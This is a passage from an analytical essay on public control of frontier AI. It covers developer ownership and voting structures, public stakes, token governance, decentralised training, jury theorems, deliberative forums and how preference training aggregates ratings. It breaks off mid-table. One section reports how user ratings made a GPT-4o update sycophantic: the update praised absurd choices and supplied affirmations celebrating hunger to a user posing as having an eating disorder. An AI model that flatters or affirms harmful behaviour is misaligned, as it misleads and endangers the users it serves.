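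These buyers cannot elect a director against the founders' wishes. Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, explains that the founders' special share has a narrow majority in the general shareholder vote, which fills only three of the seven board seats. The company's trust fills the other four, and its trustees choose their own successors. If fewer than three of the seven founders remain involved for 90 days, the special share disappears, which would leave the three seats to ordinary shareholders.

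Even without the special share, the new investors would be a minority. According to Lichtenberg, the founders also own about 240 million ordinary shares each. That is roughly 1.68 billion in total, about 1.5 times the number sold in the flotation. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together could also overrule the trust.

Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies invested far more but accepted even fewer votes, buying $26 billion of Anthropic shares that carry no vote on general matters. Several of them also supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity, and their contracts give them other rights, such as withholding finance until Anthropic reaches agreed milestones. Zinner notes that these rights are not evidence that a supplier has put pressure on the company. Still, a contract with a company that badly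 needs chips probably gives a supplier more influence than owning shares in it. Anthropic has put about 5% of its stock, worth some $70 billion at the offer price, into its own Public Benefit Fund, but those shares carry no vote on general matters either.

OpenAI's shares are not yet on a stock exchange. *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that Altman has postponed the IPO until 2027, calling now an "ill-advised moment to go public". *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says* (Berkowitz and Phifer, 2026) links the delay to worries about AI safety.

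Private investors in OpenAI do not choose its directors. After the company's restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27%, employees and other investors owned 47%, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owned about a quarter. The Foundation still appoints the whole board and can replace directors at any time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI cements new corporate structure for long term AGI mission*. The Foundation's own board has almost the same members as the company's, so its directors largely supervise themselves. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* reports that the restructuring benefited investors financially by removing a cap on their profits. Under the cap, any profit above 100 times their original stake was to go to the nonprofit.

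Anyone can buy shares in Google's parent company, Alphabet, but its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, control slightly more than half of all votes because they hold most of a class of shares with ten votes each. Other shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote. The proposal has failed every time, although in recent years it has won roughly 30% of the vote, which is most of the votes the founders don't control.

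Small shareholders have one legal tool at Anthropic, which is a public benefit corporation whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. If such a company is listed, Delaware law lets shareholders who jointly hold at least $2 million of its stock sue over that duty, so two thousand people with $1,000 each could bring a case. But the law gives directors wide discretion over how to strike the balance, so a court would be unlikely to overrule a considered decision to release a model.

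### Public stakes and dividends

People who cannot afford shares could still become owners if a public body held shares for them. One Project's *How to Make AI Serve the Public* calls for the public to hold a governing stake in every AI company above a certain size. Institutions run by citizens would cast the votes, independently of the government in power. A new Global AI Assembly could hold the shares, and citizens' assemblies would set its goals.

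Two American precedents from 2025 suggest that the terms of a public stake matter more than its size. The US government acquired almost 10% of the chipmaker Intel, but agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also obtained a "golden share" in U.S. Steel, which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters. A golden share in a frontier developer could carry a veto over releasing a model, and would cost far less than a 10% stake. However, the president controls the U.S. Steel share, which is the arrangement One Project wants to avoid.

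No frontier developer has an obvious reason to hand over such a share. One Project expects the opportunity to come in a crisis, when an AI company needs a bailout and the government can demand equity in return. The US government took majority stakes in the insurer AIG and the carmaker General Motors in bailouts after the 2008 financial crisis, but sold both within about five years. Lasting public control would require a law against selling the stake.

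One Project also proposes an AI dividend, a public share of the wealth that AI creates across the economy. Residents would decide how to spend it through participatory budgeting, in which people propose local projects and choose which to fund. The Brazilian city of Porto Alegre did this for three decades, allocating up to $160 million a year, and more than 10,000 cities have tried some version. One Project has weaker evidence for some of its other claims. For example, it wrongly describes the French climate convention's recommendations as binding.

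One Project's other precedent is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests oil revenue and pays residents an annual dividend. The fund has lasted since 1976, but residents don't vote on its investments, and in 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half. People would also receive a dividend from AGI too late for their spending to affect how developers build it. The dividend might make voters less willing to slow development, because their payments would depend on the industry's growth.

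People could also invest in an AGI project that governments control. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a joint project modelled on Intelsat, the international satellite consortium. The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and eight other founding countries would share 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that agreed not to train frontier models of their own, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. Companies and individuals could buy some of this equity, but only countries would vote.

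Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major ones, such as releasing a model, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members. Without the second condition, the United States could also make major decisions alone if private buyers took the whole 23% and the count left out their non-voting shares, because it would then have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%.

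### One token, one vote

Some blockchain projects promise to let users govern AI through digital tokens. The best known is the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, which Fetch.ai, SingularityNET and Ocean Protocol formed in 2024 as a decentralised alternative to the big developers. They planned to merge their tokens into one, which people could use to pay for AI services and to vote on the network's affairs. Ocean left in October 2025 amid a public quarrel over what it had done with a large holding of tokens. The alliance's votes do not bind OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

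In most token-governed organisations, people with more tokens have more votes. In 2022 the analytics company Chainalysis examined ten large ones and found that fewer than 1% of holders had 90% of the voting power. Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues studied 21 in 2023 and also found highly concentrated power, along with a surprising number of pointless votes. These organisations mostly provided financial services, so the figures don't measure AI networks. But the causes of concentration are general, since founders and early investors usually start with large holdings and many small holders never vote. If only 10% of tokens are used to vote, someone with just over 5% of all tokens can win alone.

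People can also borrow tokens. In April 2022 an attacker borrowed about $1 billion in cryptocurrency, used it to get more than two thirds of the votes in a project called Beanstalk, and approved a transfer of the project's reserves. The attacker repaid the loan in the same transaction, within seconds, and the project lost about $182 million. A network that controlled an advanced AI model would need at least a rule that only long-held tokens count as votes.

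Unlike an online poll, token voting gives people nothing to gain from creating fake accounts. Someone who divides 1,000 tokens among 1,000 accounts still has 1,000 votes. The drawback is that people with more money can get more votes.

### Training on other people's computers

Volunteers can assemble large amounts of computing power. In April 2020, volunteers helping with Covid-19 research gave the Folding@home project more than two billion billion calculations per second, which was more than any supercomputer of the time could perform. But Folding@home could divide its work into separate simulations, while computers that train one language model together have to keep combining their results.

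INTELLECT-1, an early large attempt from late 2024, linked computers on several continents to train a model with 10 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Covenant-72B was the largest run of this kind when it came out in March 2026, and anyone with suitable hardware could join. It has 72 billion parameters and trained on about 1.1 trillion words and word fragments. Researchers estimate the computation for such a run as six operations per parameter per fragment:

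6 × (72 × 10⁹) × (1.1 × 10¹²) ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ operations

Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ floating-point operations. Covenant-72B therefore used about a thousandth of the computation of a frontier model that was already eight months old. Covenant-72B used about eight times as much computation as INTELLECT-1, but the computation used to train frontier models has been growing at a similar rate, so the gap has not clearly narrowed.

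Slow internet connections are one obstacle. A full set of changes to Covenant-72B's parameters is about 144 gigabytes and would take 16 hours to upload at 20 megabits per second. Engineers get around this by letting each participant train alone for a while and then compress the changes before sending them. Compressing them a hundredfold cuts the upload to about ten minutes.

Memory use is harder to reduce. Ordinary training methods need about 16 bytes per parameter, or more than a terabyte for a model the size of Covenant-72B, while the best gaming graphics cards have 32 gigabytes. Covenant-72B's participants each supplied a server with eight data-centre chips and earned tokens for their work, so they were more like contractors than people lending a home computer.

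The people who contributed computing power did not get much of a say either. The organisers chose the design and the training text, and participants who disagreed could only leave. Leaving was a weak threat because the organisers could have rented the same computing power for about half a million dollars. The start-up Pluralis wants to give contributors more leverage by splitting a model so that nobody ever holds a complete copy. It would also give them shares in the model based on how much work their machines do, so the owners of the most chips would have the largest shares.

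Decentralised training is a more promising way to build an alternative model than to steer the frontier developers. If it ever caught up with them, it could also undermine other kinds of public steering. Inspectors can count the chips in a large data centre, but would find it much harder to check or stop a training run spread across thousands of sites in fifty countries.

### Compared to what?

The usual objection to all of these schemes is that they give richer people more influence, whereas under the all-affected principle people would have a say whether or not they can pay. A clerk in Manila who loses her job to AGI has a strong claim to a say in its development but probably can't afford shares. The poorer half of the world's adults own about 2% of its wealth, so they would have at most about 2% of the votes even if they invested everything they had.

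Bostrom accepts that this is unfair but asks "compared to what?" Neither an American government project nor a company that sold no shares to the public would give the clerk a vote. Under open investment, a government, charity or religious organisation could buy shares for people like her and let them decide democratically how to use the votes. He thinks a project run by the United Nations would include more people, but doubts that the governments and companies now in charge would agree to it.

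This reply is convincing about profits, because if AGI makes its owners immensely rich, it is better for a Philippine pension fund to be among them than for Americans to own everything. It is less convincing about influence, because it depends on the shares carrying useful votes. Since Bostrom published the model in June 2025, Anthropic has moved towards it by opening its ownership to the public. But a fund could now spend $75 billion on ordinary shares, about 5% of the company, and still be unable to elect a director without the founders' support.

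Regulation is another option besides shareholder control and nationalisation. Bostrom leaves safety rules to governments, which can regulate a company without owning any of it. An American voter might have more influence over Anthropic through Congress than through the company's annual meeting. The clerk can't vote for Congress, but her own government could set conditions for selling AI in the Philippines.

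Shareholders may also want the wrong things. If a two-year pause took 10% off Anthropic's value, its owners would lose about $150 billion, and many of them would lobby against the pause. Wide ownership, which protects a company from seizure, could then also shield it from a slowdown that most people wanted. Bostrom might answer that shareholders would care about more than profit because AGI would affect them in so many other ways. This is plausible for a large pension fund that owns part of almost every company and whose members have to live with the results. Such funds could refuse to buy shares without proper voting rights, but they would have to act together, since Anthropic found buyers for $93.5 billion of stock on the current terms.

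## How good is a large public's judgement about advanced AI?

Shareholder votes favour people with money. Surveys, assemblies and ballots avoid this by counting everyone equally, but they give someone who has never used a chatbot the same say as someone who builds them. The best-known argument that a group this mixed can still judge well is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

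### Condorcet's jury theorem

Condorcet considered a group that chooses between two answers by majority vote. One answer is correct, and each member has the same probability *p* of choosing it. He also assumed independence, which means that when one member is right, the others are no more or less likely to be right. For a group with an odd number of members, *n*, the probability of a correct majority is

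*P* = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed from *k* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *k* = *n*

where *k* is the number of members who are right and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways of choosing *k* people from *n*. If three people are each right 55% of the time, all three are right about 17% of the time and exactly two are right about 41% of the time. The majority is therefore right a little over 57% of the time, slightly more often than one person alone. Larger groups do much better, or much worse:

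| How often each person is right | Majority of 11 | Majority of 101 | Majority of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% | 37% | 16% | less than 0.1% |
| 55% | 63% | 84% | more than 99.9% |
| 60% | 75% | 98% | more than 99.9% |

The Condorcet Jury Theorem supports consulting a large public only if people are right more often than not. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (Romaniega, 2021) shows that, without evidence that voters are competent, the majority in an arbitrary sequence of voters almost surely fails to converge on the truth.

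High average accuracy can also hide a serious weakness. If one in 50 new models is dangerous and the public approves every model, the public is right 98% of the time but wrong about every dangerous one, and asking more people won't help. For safety decisions, people have to be right more often than not about the dangerous models in particular.

Many questions about AI have more than two answers, which makes the public's task easier in one respect. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), Christian List and Robert Goodin showed that each voter then only has to be more likely to choose the correct option than any single wrong one. Suppose each person has a 40% chance of choosing the best of three speeds of AI development and a 30% chance of choosing each of the others. In a group of 1,001 such people, the best speed will get the most votes more than 99.9%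 of the time, even though most of them choose wrongly.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

A secret ballot stops voters from copying one another's votes, but it doesn't guarantee that their judgements are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that people who never meet can still make the same mistake if they have seen the same misleading evidence. Statisticians measure this dependence with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if one person's being right has no bearing on whether another is right, and 1 if they are always right or wrong together.

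*The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), a study of teams of AI agents, uses a formula that converts *N* correlated voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

*N*(effective) = *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)ρ)

If people's judgements have a correlation of 0.1, a group of 1,001 provides roughly as much information as ten independent people (1,001/101). Ten is also the limit for a group of any size, because the equivalent number of independent people can't exceed one divided by the correlation. Consulting a billion chatbot users would therefore provide about the same amount of information. If each person is right 55% of the time, the majority is right about 62% of the time by the study's approximation, compared with over 99.9% for independent voters. Raising individual accuracy to 60% would raise the majority's to 74%, while adding people would make almost no difference.

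Even 62% is too optimistic if the correlation comes from a single dominant source. In a standard model, each voter sometimes copies an opinion leader, and *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) translates this model into correlations. Suppose the leader and the voters are each right 55% of the time when judging for themselves, and each voter copies the leader a third of the time. The correlation between any two voters is then a third squared, or about 0.11. When the leader is wrong, a voter is right only by not copying and then judging correctly, which happens about 37% of the time. The majority in a group of 1,001 will almost certainly be wrong whenever the leader is, so the group is right only 55% of the time. In a very large group, the leader decides the result if each voter copies more than one time in eleven.

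This matters for AGI because few people can observe a frontier model under test. Most learn about such models from a handful of company announcements, news stories and films, and increasingly from the chatbots themselves. In *Democratizing AI Governance*, Ter-Minassian (2025) describes some coverage as exaggerating the threat and some as overstating what AI can do. These distortions might cancel out over a year, but they won't if one frightening incident or impressive product launch dominates the news in the week of the vote.

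A large public can reach the right answer even when most people are ignorant, provided their guesses are random. Supporters of public judgement sometimes cite this "miracle of aggregation" to argue that ignorance cancels out even if propaganda doesn't. If 100 of 1,001 people know the right answer and the other 901 guess at random between two answers, the majority is right more than 99.9% of the time. But if a misleading story makes each of the 901 only 43% likely to be right, the majority is right about 19% of the time.

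Their better reply is that experts make correlated mistakes too. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* (Broomell and Budescu, 2009) found that judges agree largely because the cues they rely on are correlated. When this happens, they note, it often isn't worth consulting many experts, because each extra one adds so little. AI researchers read many of the same papers, and many work for the same few companies. By the formula above, 50 experts with a correlation of 0.3 are worth about three independent ones. They may still be more accurate than the public, but their unanimity is weaker evidence than it appears.

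Recruiting people with different sources of information helps more than recruiting more people who share the same sources. Suppose the correlation between two people's judgements is 0.1 if they live in the same country and 0.01 if they live in different countries. A thousand people from one country are then worth about ten independent people, but 50 from each of 20 countries are worth about 65. This is a good argument for global assemblies, though the benefit will be smaller if newspapers everywhere repeat the same announcements from the same American companies.

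### Questions of value and questions of fact

All of this arithmetic assumes that the question has a correct answer that doesn't depend on the vote. There is a correct answer to whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, and a virologist is more likely to find it than a randomly chosen adult. Philosophers disagree about whether value questions, such as whether a chatbot should write erotica, have correct answers. If they do, nobody has shown that AI engineers find them more often than nurses or bus drivers.

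If a question has no correct answer, the jury theorem gives no reason to trust a large group over a small one. The case for asking the public then rests on people's right to a say rather than on their accuracy. But people do know useful things about their own lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version of the theorem in which each voter judges only which option is best for them personally. A majority can then serve the common interest even if nobody has tried to work out what it is. An office worker may know nothing about how a model works and still be the best judge of whether a year's warning would have been enough to retrain.

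The August 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum divides the work between assemblies, which set values and review conduct, and specialists, who diagnose incidents. This division is sensible for many decisions. For example, if a model starts behaving strangely inside a hospital's computers, the diagnosis should not wait for 100 assembly members to learn how to read its logs.

The division between public values and expert facts is harder to maintain when the question is how much catastrophic risk to accept. Suppose an assembly allows a new model at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction. One team of evaluators estimates the chance at 1 in 100,000, and another at 1 in 100. The model is well within the limit on the first estimate and a hundred times over it on the second. The assembly has expressed a value by setting the limit, but whether the developer can release the model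 depends on which team the officials believe.

The limit also depends on facts. Members will want to know what the model would do for medicine, and whether a less careful company would release something similar a few months later. Their answers may also depend on the wording. With about eight billion people alive, a 1 in 10,000 chance of extinction amounts to 800,000 expected deaths, and someone who accepted the probability might well reject the death toll. Some members would object that even this figure understates the loss, because it leaves out everyone who would have been born later.

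An assembly could avoid part of the problem by deciding what should happen when experts disagree. For example, it could forbid a release if any of three qualified teams put the risk above the limit, or it could use the middle estimate. An assembly is well suited to this choice, which is mainly about how cautious to be, but somebody would still have to decide which teams were qualified. Individual tasks can therefore be separated reasonably well into questions of value and questions of fact, but the assembly and the experts have to take turns. The assembly sets a rule in response to the experts' range of estimates, and the experts then apply it.

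In an emergency, officials can easily treat a decision about values as purely technical. Ter-Minassian gives the Covid-19 lockdowns as a case in which epidemiologists' expertise necessarily took priority over public opinion. Epidemiologists knew more than the public about how the virus spread, but how much schooling children should lose to protect older people was a question of values, and citizens could discuss it before the next pandemic. An assembly could likewise decide in advance whether officials may shut down an AI service that hospitals rely on, and for how long.

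### Does deliberation improve judgement?

An organiser with a fixed budget can consult more people or prepare fewer people better. *More, better or different?* (2024) examines this choice mathematically. The jury formula shows how preparing fewer people can produce a more accurate majority. A majority of 101 independent people who are each right 55% of the time is right 84% of the time, but a majority of 25 people trained to be right 65% of the time is right 94% of the time. Whether a weekend of discussion can improve people's judgement by anything like this much is an empirical question.

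The most detailed figures on learning come from Meta's 2023 forum on AI chatbots, in which 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed 38 proposals over a weekend. Chang, Ciesla and colleagues (2024), in *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis*, asked participants five factual questions before and after the forum. The briefing materials contained all the answers.

| Share answering correctly, before → after | Brazil | Germany | Spain | United States |
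|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it means when a chatbot "hallucinates" | 25% → 33% | 40% → 60% | 29% → 46% | 34% → 50% |
| What data language models train on | 23% → 27% | 28% → 41% | 13% → 21% | 20% → 24% |
| Average of all five questions | 30% → 34% | 36% → 48% | 35% → 45% | 41% → 50% |

People clearly learned something, but most still knew little. After a weekend devoted to chatbots, three quarters of the Americans could not say what data the models behind them are trained on. As scores rose on the questions with a single correct answer, fewer people answered "don't know", so Chang and colleagues think participants mostly filled gaps in their knowledge rather than corrected false beliefs. This is somewhat discouraging, because confident false beliefs damage a group's judgement more than gaps do. The table covers only participants, and some of the gain may have come from seeing the same questions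 twice.

Participants' opinions also changed. The share who thought AI had a positive impact rose from 50% to 54% in the United States and from 66% to 75% in Spain. Agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data also rose by over 11 percentage points in both countries, so participants didn't simply become less critical. Among Brazilians aged 18 to 24, support for letting chatbots use past conversations without telling the user fell by about 30 percentage points, but that group had only around 50 participants.

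A change of opinion isn't necessarily an improvement, and the company that sponsored this forum sells AI. The share of Brazilian participants who had used ChatGPT or something similar rose from 62% to 74% during the exercise. Trying a chatbot probably helped some of them judge the technology better. But a sceptic could equally call the event a successful product demonstration, even though an outside advisory committee had vetted the briefings.

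A control group helps to separate the effects of deliberation from those of the survey itself. *Beyond Polarization* (Goyal, Gelauff and colleagues, 2026) compared people who took part in Meta's 2022 and 2023 forums with people who only answered the surveys. It used Kendall's τ to measure whether the ranking of participants by their support for a proposal changed. The measure is based on whether, in each pair of people, the one who supported the proposal more strongly before still does so after. It equals 1 if the ranking stays the same, even if everyone moves in the same direction.

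Deliberation reshuffled opinions more than the surveys alone did on 97% of the questions in 2022 and 93% in 2023. People who only answered the surveys moved closer together, while those who deliberated converged on some issues and moved apart on others. This suggests that people were reconsidering their views rather than just drifting towards the middle. But reconsidering can also lead people to a worse view, and the researchers had no correct answers to compare the opinions with.

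Comparisons with the control groups may also be biased. The organisers of the 2023 forum randomly assigned interested people to deliberate or to serve as controls, but only 39% of those invited to deliberate took part, while 74% of the controls completed the final survey. People willing to give up a weekend may be more open to changing their minds. This is less worrying because the two groups started with similar opinions on most proposals.

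Goyal and colleagues used an AI model to classify 6,232 statements from 116 small-group discussions on politics, climate and the economy, held at American colleges as part of a separate event. When members spoke in favour of a proposal, their group tended to move towards it, including those who hadn't spoken on the subject. The link was stronger when the speakers gave good reasons, but new information made no comparable difference. This is only a correlation, but it is roughly what advocates of deliberation would hope for.

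Deliberation also leads people in the same room to share the same reasons, and therefore the same mistakes. Suppose it doubles the correlation between 1,001 people from 0.1 to 0.2. They are then equivalent to five independent voters instead of ten. By the same approximation as before, individual accuracy has to rise from 55% to 57% to keep the majority as accurate as it was. If it rises to 65%, the majority is right 76% of the time instead of 62%, so the loss of independence is well worth accepting.

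In a Norwegian experiment with a control group, participants discussed using AI in public services to decide where refugees should live, to help people on welfare into work, and to decide on parole. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) found that participants became more supportive as they learned more about these uses. Stanford University reports that participants in its forum on AI agents became more open to using them in medicine and finance, provided there were safeguards for privacy or user control, a conditional answer that is more useful to a developer than a yes or no.

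People may get some of these effects without talking to one another. The Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes an experiment in which over 4,000 Americans each talked to one of six frontier models about a subject from earlier deliberative polls, such as tax reform, or about travel as a control. The conversations shifted people's views by similar amounts whichever model they used, and the shifts tended to resemble those in the polls. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to inform millions of people cheaply. But relying on models for this would also make a few of them the shared source for nearly everyone's judgement, including their judgement of the companies that make those models.

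These studies concern uses of AI that people can picture. In October 2025 the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* likewise asked 254 people, with 340 more in control groups, about algorithms in work, healthcare and housing. The results may not apply to questions about the pace of AGI development, where members would have to weigh events that have never happened. Organisers could test this by asking members, before and after they deliberate, to forecast the answers to questions that will be settled within a year. If the forecasts didn't improve, there would be less reason to trust members' views on more distant risks.

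### How users' ratings made GPT-4o a flatterer

Millions of people already give AI companies their judgement without deliberation when they click thumbs-up or thumbs-down under a chatbot's answer. These clicks helped produce a ChatGPT update that flattered users, which OpenAI withdrew in April 2025.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In preference training, OpenAI combines several signals that score a model's answers. When it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, the new signal seems to have weakened the main one, which had kept flattery in check.

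The update passed OpenAI's standard tests, but none of them specifically measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. In a small trial, users liked the updated model. Some of the company's expert testers said that it "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' approval and began releasing it on April 24.

*The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how ChatGPT praised a user for prioritising what mattered most after the user claimed to have diverted a runaway trolley to save a toaster, killing three cows and two cats. Another user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations to celebrate hunger, and the model supplied them. OpenAI began withdrawing the ChatGPT update on April 28 and later called the launch "the wrong call".

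The jury theorem shows why a larger sample of ratings would not have prevented this. Suppose users prefer the more flattering of two answers 55% of the time, even when the franker one would serve them better. With 1,001 independent ratings, the flattering answer gets a majority more than 99.9% of the time. More data makes the company more confident in the wrong answer, and no method of combining the ratings can remove an error that most raters share.

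OpenAI shares the blame for this, because it chose to turn the clicks into a training signal after researchers had warned for years that training on human ratings encourages flattery. In its first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Users also identified the fault quickly once they compared answers and thought about what the model was doing, although some later campaigned to keep GPT-4o. The clicks recorded whether people enjoyed an answer, not whether they wanted a chatbot that praised everyone.

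OpenAI has since promised to block a launch over flattery and similar faults even if users in a trial like the model. That is probably the right policy for faults like flattery. It also lets a few employees overrule thousands of users based on an impression, while users have no comparable way to overrule the employees.

### Quality controls and who applies them

Every method of improving a crowd's judgement requires somebody to decide which judgements are good. The crudest method is screening, which excludes people who fail a quiz or answer carelessly. It is hard to object to an attention check that removes people who click at random, but a knowledge test is much riskier. If Meta's forum had counted only participants who could define a hallucination after the weekend, it would have excluded 40% of the Germans but 67% of the Brazilians, changing the balance between countries even on questions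 unrelated to hallucinations.

The philosopher David Estlund accepts that some people judge better than others, but argues that nobody can identify them beyond reasonable doubt, so those excluded could rightly object to being ruled by the rest. This objection is strong for questions of value but weaker for technical ones, where few people would object to leaving the inspection of a model's code to those who can read it.

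Organisers can also ask for written reasons, as OpenAI did in its collective alignment study. Reasons show whether someone has misunderstood the question, and having to give them may make people think harder. But whoever reads the reasons gets to decide which ones count, and is likely to favour people who write fluently. In a large consultation, the reader will probably be an AI model. Many participants will also ask a chatbot to write their reasons, which makes them look more thoughtful and less independent than they are.

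Expert briefings raise everyone's knowledge, but they also give everyone the same source of error. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a very large group is at best right about as often as its shared evidence is not misleading. Ter-Minassian reports that some members of France's climate convention felt experts were steering them, especially when the experts' advice conflicted with what the members wanted. They may have been resisting manipulation or just unwelcome facts, and an outsider would find it hard to tell which.

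Asking people the same question twice, perhaps in different words, shows who answers inconsistently. But people who have learned something in between will also change their answers, and a rule that discounts inconsistent answers would penalise them for learning. Greater agreement among respondents the second time doesn't prove they are right either, since views in Meta's control groups converged without any briefing. If support for a pause is 60% in March and 48% in May, an organiser who decides which survey counts can largely determine the outcome.

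The most powerful method is to give more weight to people with a good track record. For independent voters, the best weight is the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the voter is right, so someone who is right 80% of the time should count as much as about seven people who are right 55% of the time. *Wanted*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias about the forecasting project DAGGRE, reports that a few dozen of the project's thousands of participants supplied most of the value. Romaniega shows that such weights can make the jury theorem hold where it would otherwise fail, even if everyone keeps at least one vote and the weights only roughly track competence.

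But track records take time to establish. Someone who has answered 100 yes-or-no questions and got 60 right is only just distinguishable from someone guessing. The record also has to be relevant. Skill at predicting next year's benchmark scores may not extend to predicting whether AGI will escape human control, and nobody has a track record on that question. The question of how much risk is acceptable may never have a correct answer to score people against.

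Whoever chooses the scored questions can therefore affect whose views get the most weight. Questions about model releases would favour people who work at AI companies, and questions about unemployment would favour economists. If a few dozen people ended up with most of the weight, a company could also influence the result by hiring some of them.

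## How can millions of judgements be combined into one decision?

A convener could avoid deciding whose judgement is best by giving everyone one vote. The convener would still need an aggregation rule, a procedure for turning many judgements into one result, and different rules can produce different winners from the same votes.

### Pause, pace or race

Suppose a global assembly has three options for frontier AI: pause development, slow it down, or let the companies race. Its members fall into three equal groups.

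| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | Pause | Pace | Race |
| Group B | Pace | Race | Pause |
| Group C | Race | Pause | Pace |

Majority voting can produce a cycle if an assembly splits into three equal groups. Group A prefers pausing to pacing and pacing to racing. Group B prefers pacing to racing and racing to pausing. Group C prefers racing to pausing and pausing to pacing. Pausing then beats pacing, pacing beats racing, and racing beats pausing, each by two to one. Whatever the assembly chooses, two thirds of its members would prefer the same alternative. Condorcet described this kind of majority cycle in the same 1785 work as his jury theorem.

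The person who sets the order of voting can pick the winner, because the option left out of the first vote always wins. If members first vote between pausing and pacing, pausing wins but then loses to racing. If they start with pacing and racing, pausing wins in the end. If they start with racing and pausing, pacing wins in the end.

The cycle depends on Group C, whose members think pacing is the worst option, perhaps because they expect it to give up the lead without making anyone safe. This view is coherent but probably uncommon. If nobody ranked pacing last, there would be no cycle, and one option would beat or at least tie with each of the others. Discussion may make such cycles less likely. In 2013 Christian List, Robert Luskin and colleagues compared participants' rankings before and after a series of deliberative polls, and found that deliberation brought them closer to agreeing on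 which options lay between which others.

Cycles are one example of a general problem. In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining rankings of three or more options can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a consistent group ranking, without cycles, whatever rankings people submit.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
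- No one person's ranking always prevails.

Majority votes between pairs of options break the first condition. Plurality voting, in which the option with the most first choices wins, breaks the condition about pairs. Suppose 40% of voters want to race, 32% to pause and 28% to pace, and those who want to pause or pace all prefer each other's option to racing. Racing wins with 40%. If the convener leaves pacing off the ballot, pausing beats racing by 60% to 40%, although nobody has changed their mind.

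Arrow's theorem means that a convener has to give something up, but it doesn't make all rules equally bad. The choice of rule also has practical effects. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) describes evidence from cities such as Aarau in Switzerland, which adopted a fairer voting method for choosing local projects. More projects won, and the winners represented more of the voters and covered the city more evenly.

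### The hidden election in preference training

AI developers also combine conflicting judgements when they train a model on people's preferences, although they rarely describe this as voting. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, explain that the usual method gives each possible answer a single score, called a reward. The developer fits the scores to raters' choices between pairs of answers with a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model:

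Probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*A − *r*B))

Here *r*A and *r*B are the rewards for the two answers. If 60% of raters prefer A, the formula gives A a reward about 0.41 higher than B's. The gap is smaller when raters are more evenly divided. But the developer then trains the model to produce answers with high rewards, and if this training is strong enough, the model gives answer A almost every time. The 40% who preferred B then have very little effect on what the model does.

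With more than two answers, preference training can favour one answer even when most raters rank another first. In 2023 Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that when raters differ in ways the developer doesn't record, preference training in effect runs a Borda count, a voting rule in which an answer earns a point each time a rater ranks another answer below it. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C, and 40 rank them B, C, A. Answer A earns 120 points, B earns 140 and C earns 40, so B wins even though 60 of the 100 raters prefer A. Without C, A would have won by 60 to 40.

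B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last. But the developer can change the winner by changing which other answers it shows the raters, possibly without realising it.

Bao and colleagues add that some developers discard examples on which raters disagree. In a small pilot, they gave four models 91 prompts that involved conflicting aims, disagreement between legitimate groups, or missing information. Only 13.7% of the responses fully recognised the difficulty and dealt with it appropriately. The prompts were synthetic and chosen to be hard, so this figure is weak evidence about everyday use.

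### Bridging

Bridging ranks proposals by how much support they draw from groups that usually disagree. The best-known example is Polis, the online tool Anthropic used in its experiment with a publicly written constitution. *The Structure of Bridging* (Blair, de Raaij and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Participants submit comments and vote on other people's. The software estimates the missing votes, places people who vote alike near one another on a two-dimensional map, and divides the map into groups. For each comment, it then multiplies together the proportions of each group that agree. Polis calls the result group-aware or group-informed consensus.

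Suppose Polis finds one group of 900 people and another of 100. Statement 1 is supported by 90% of the large group and 20% of the small one, while Statement 2 is supported by 70% of each. Statement 1 wins on overall support, by 83% to 70%. Remesh, a similar platform, scores each statement by its support in the least favourable group, so Statement 2 would win there, by 70% to 20%. *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) gives a formula that includes both rules as special cases, along with a compromise that weights each group by the square root of its size.

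| Rule | Statement 1 | Statement 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall support | 83% | 70% | 1 |
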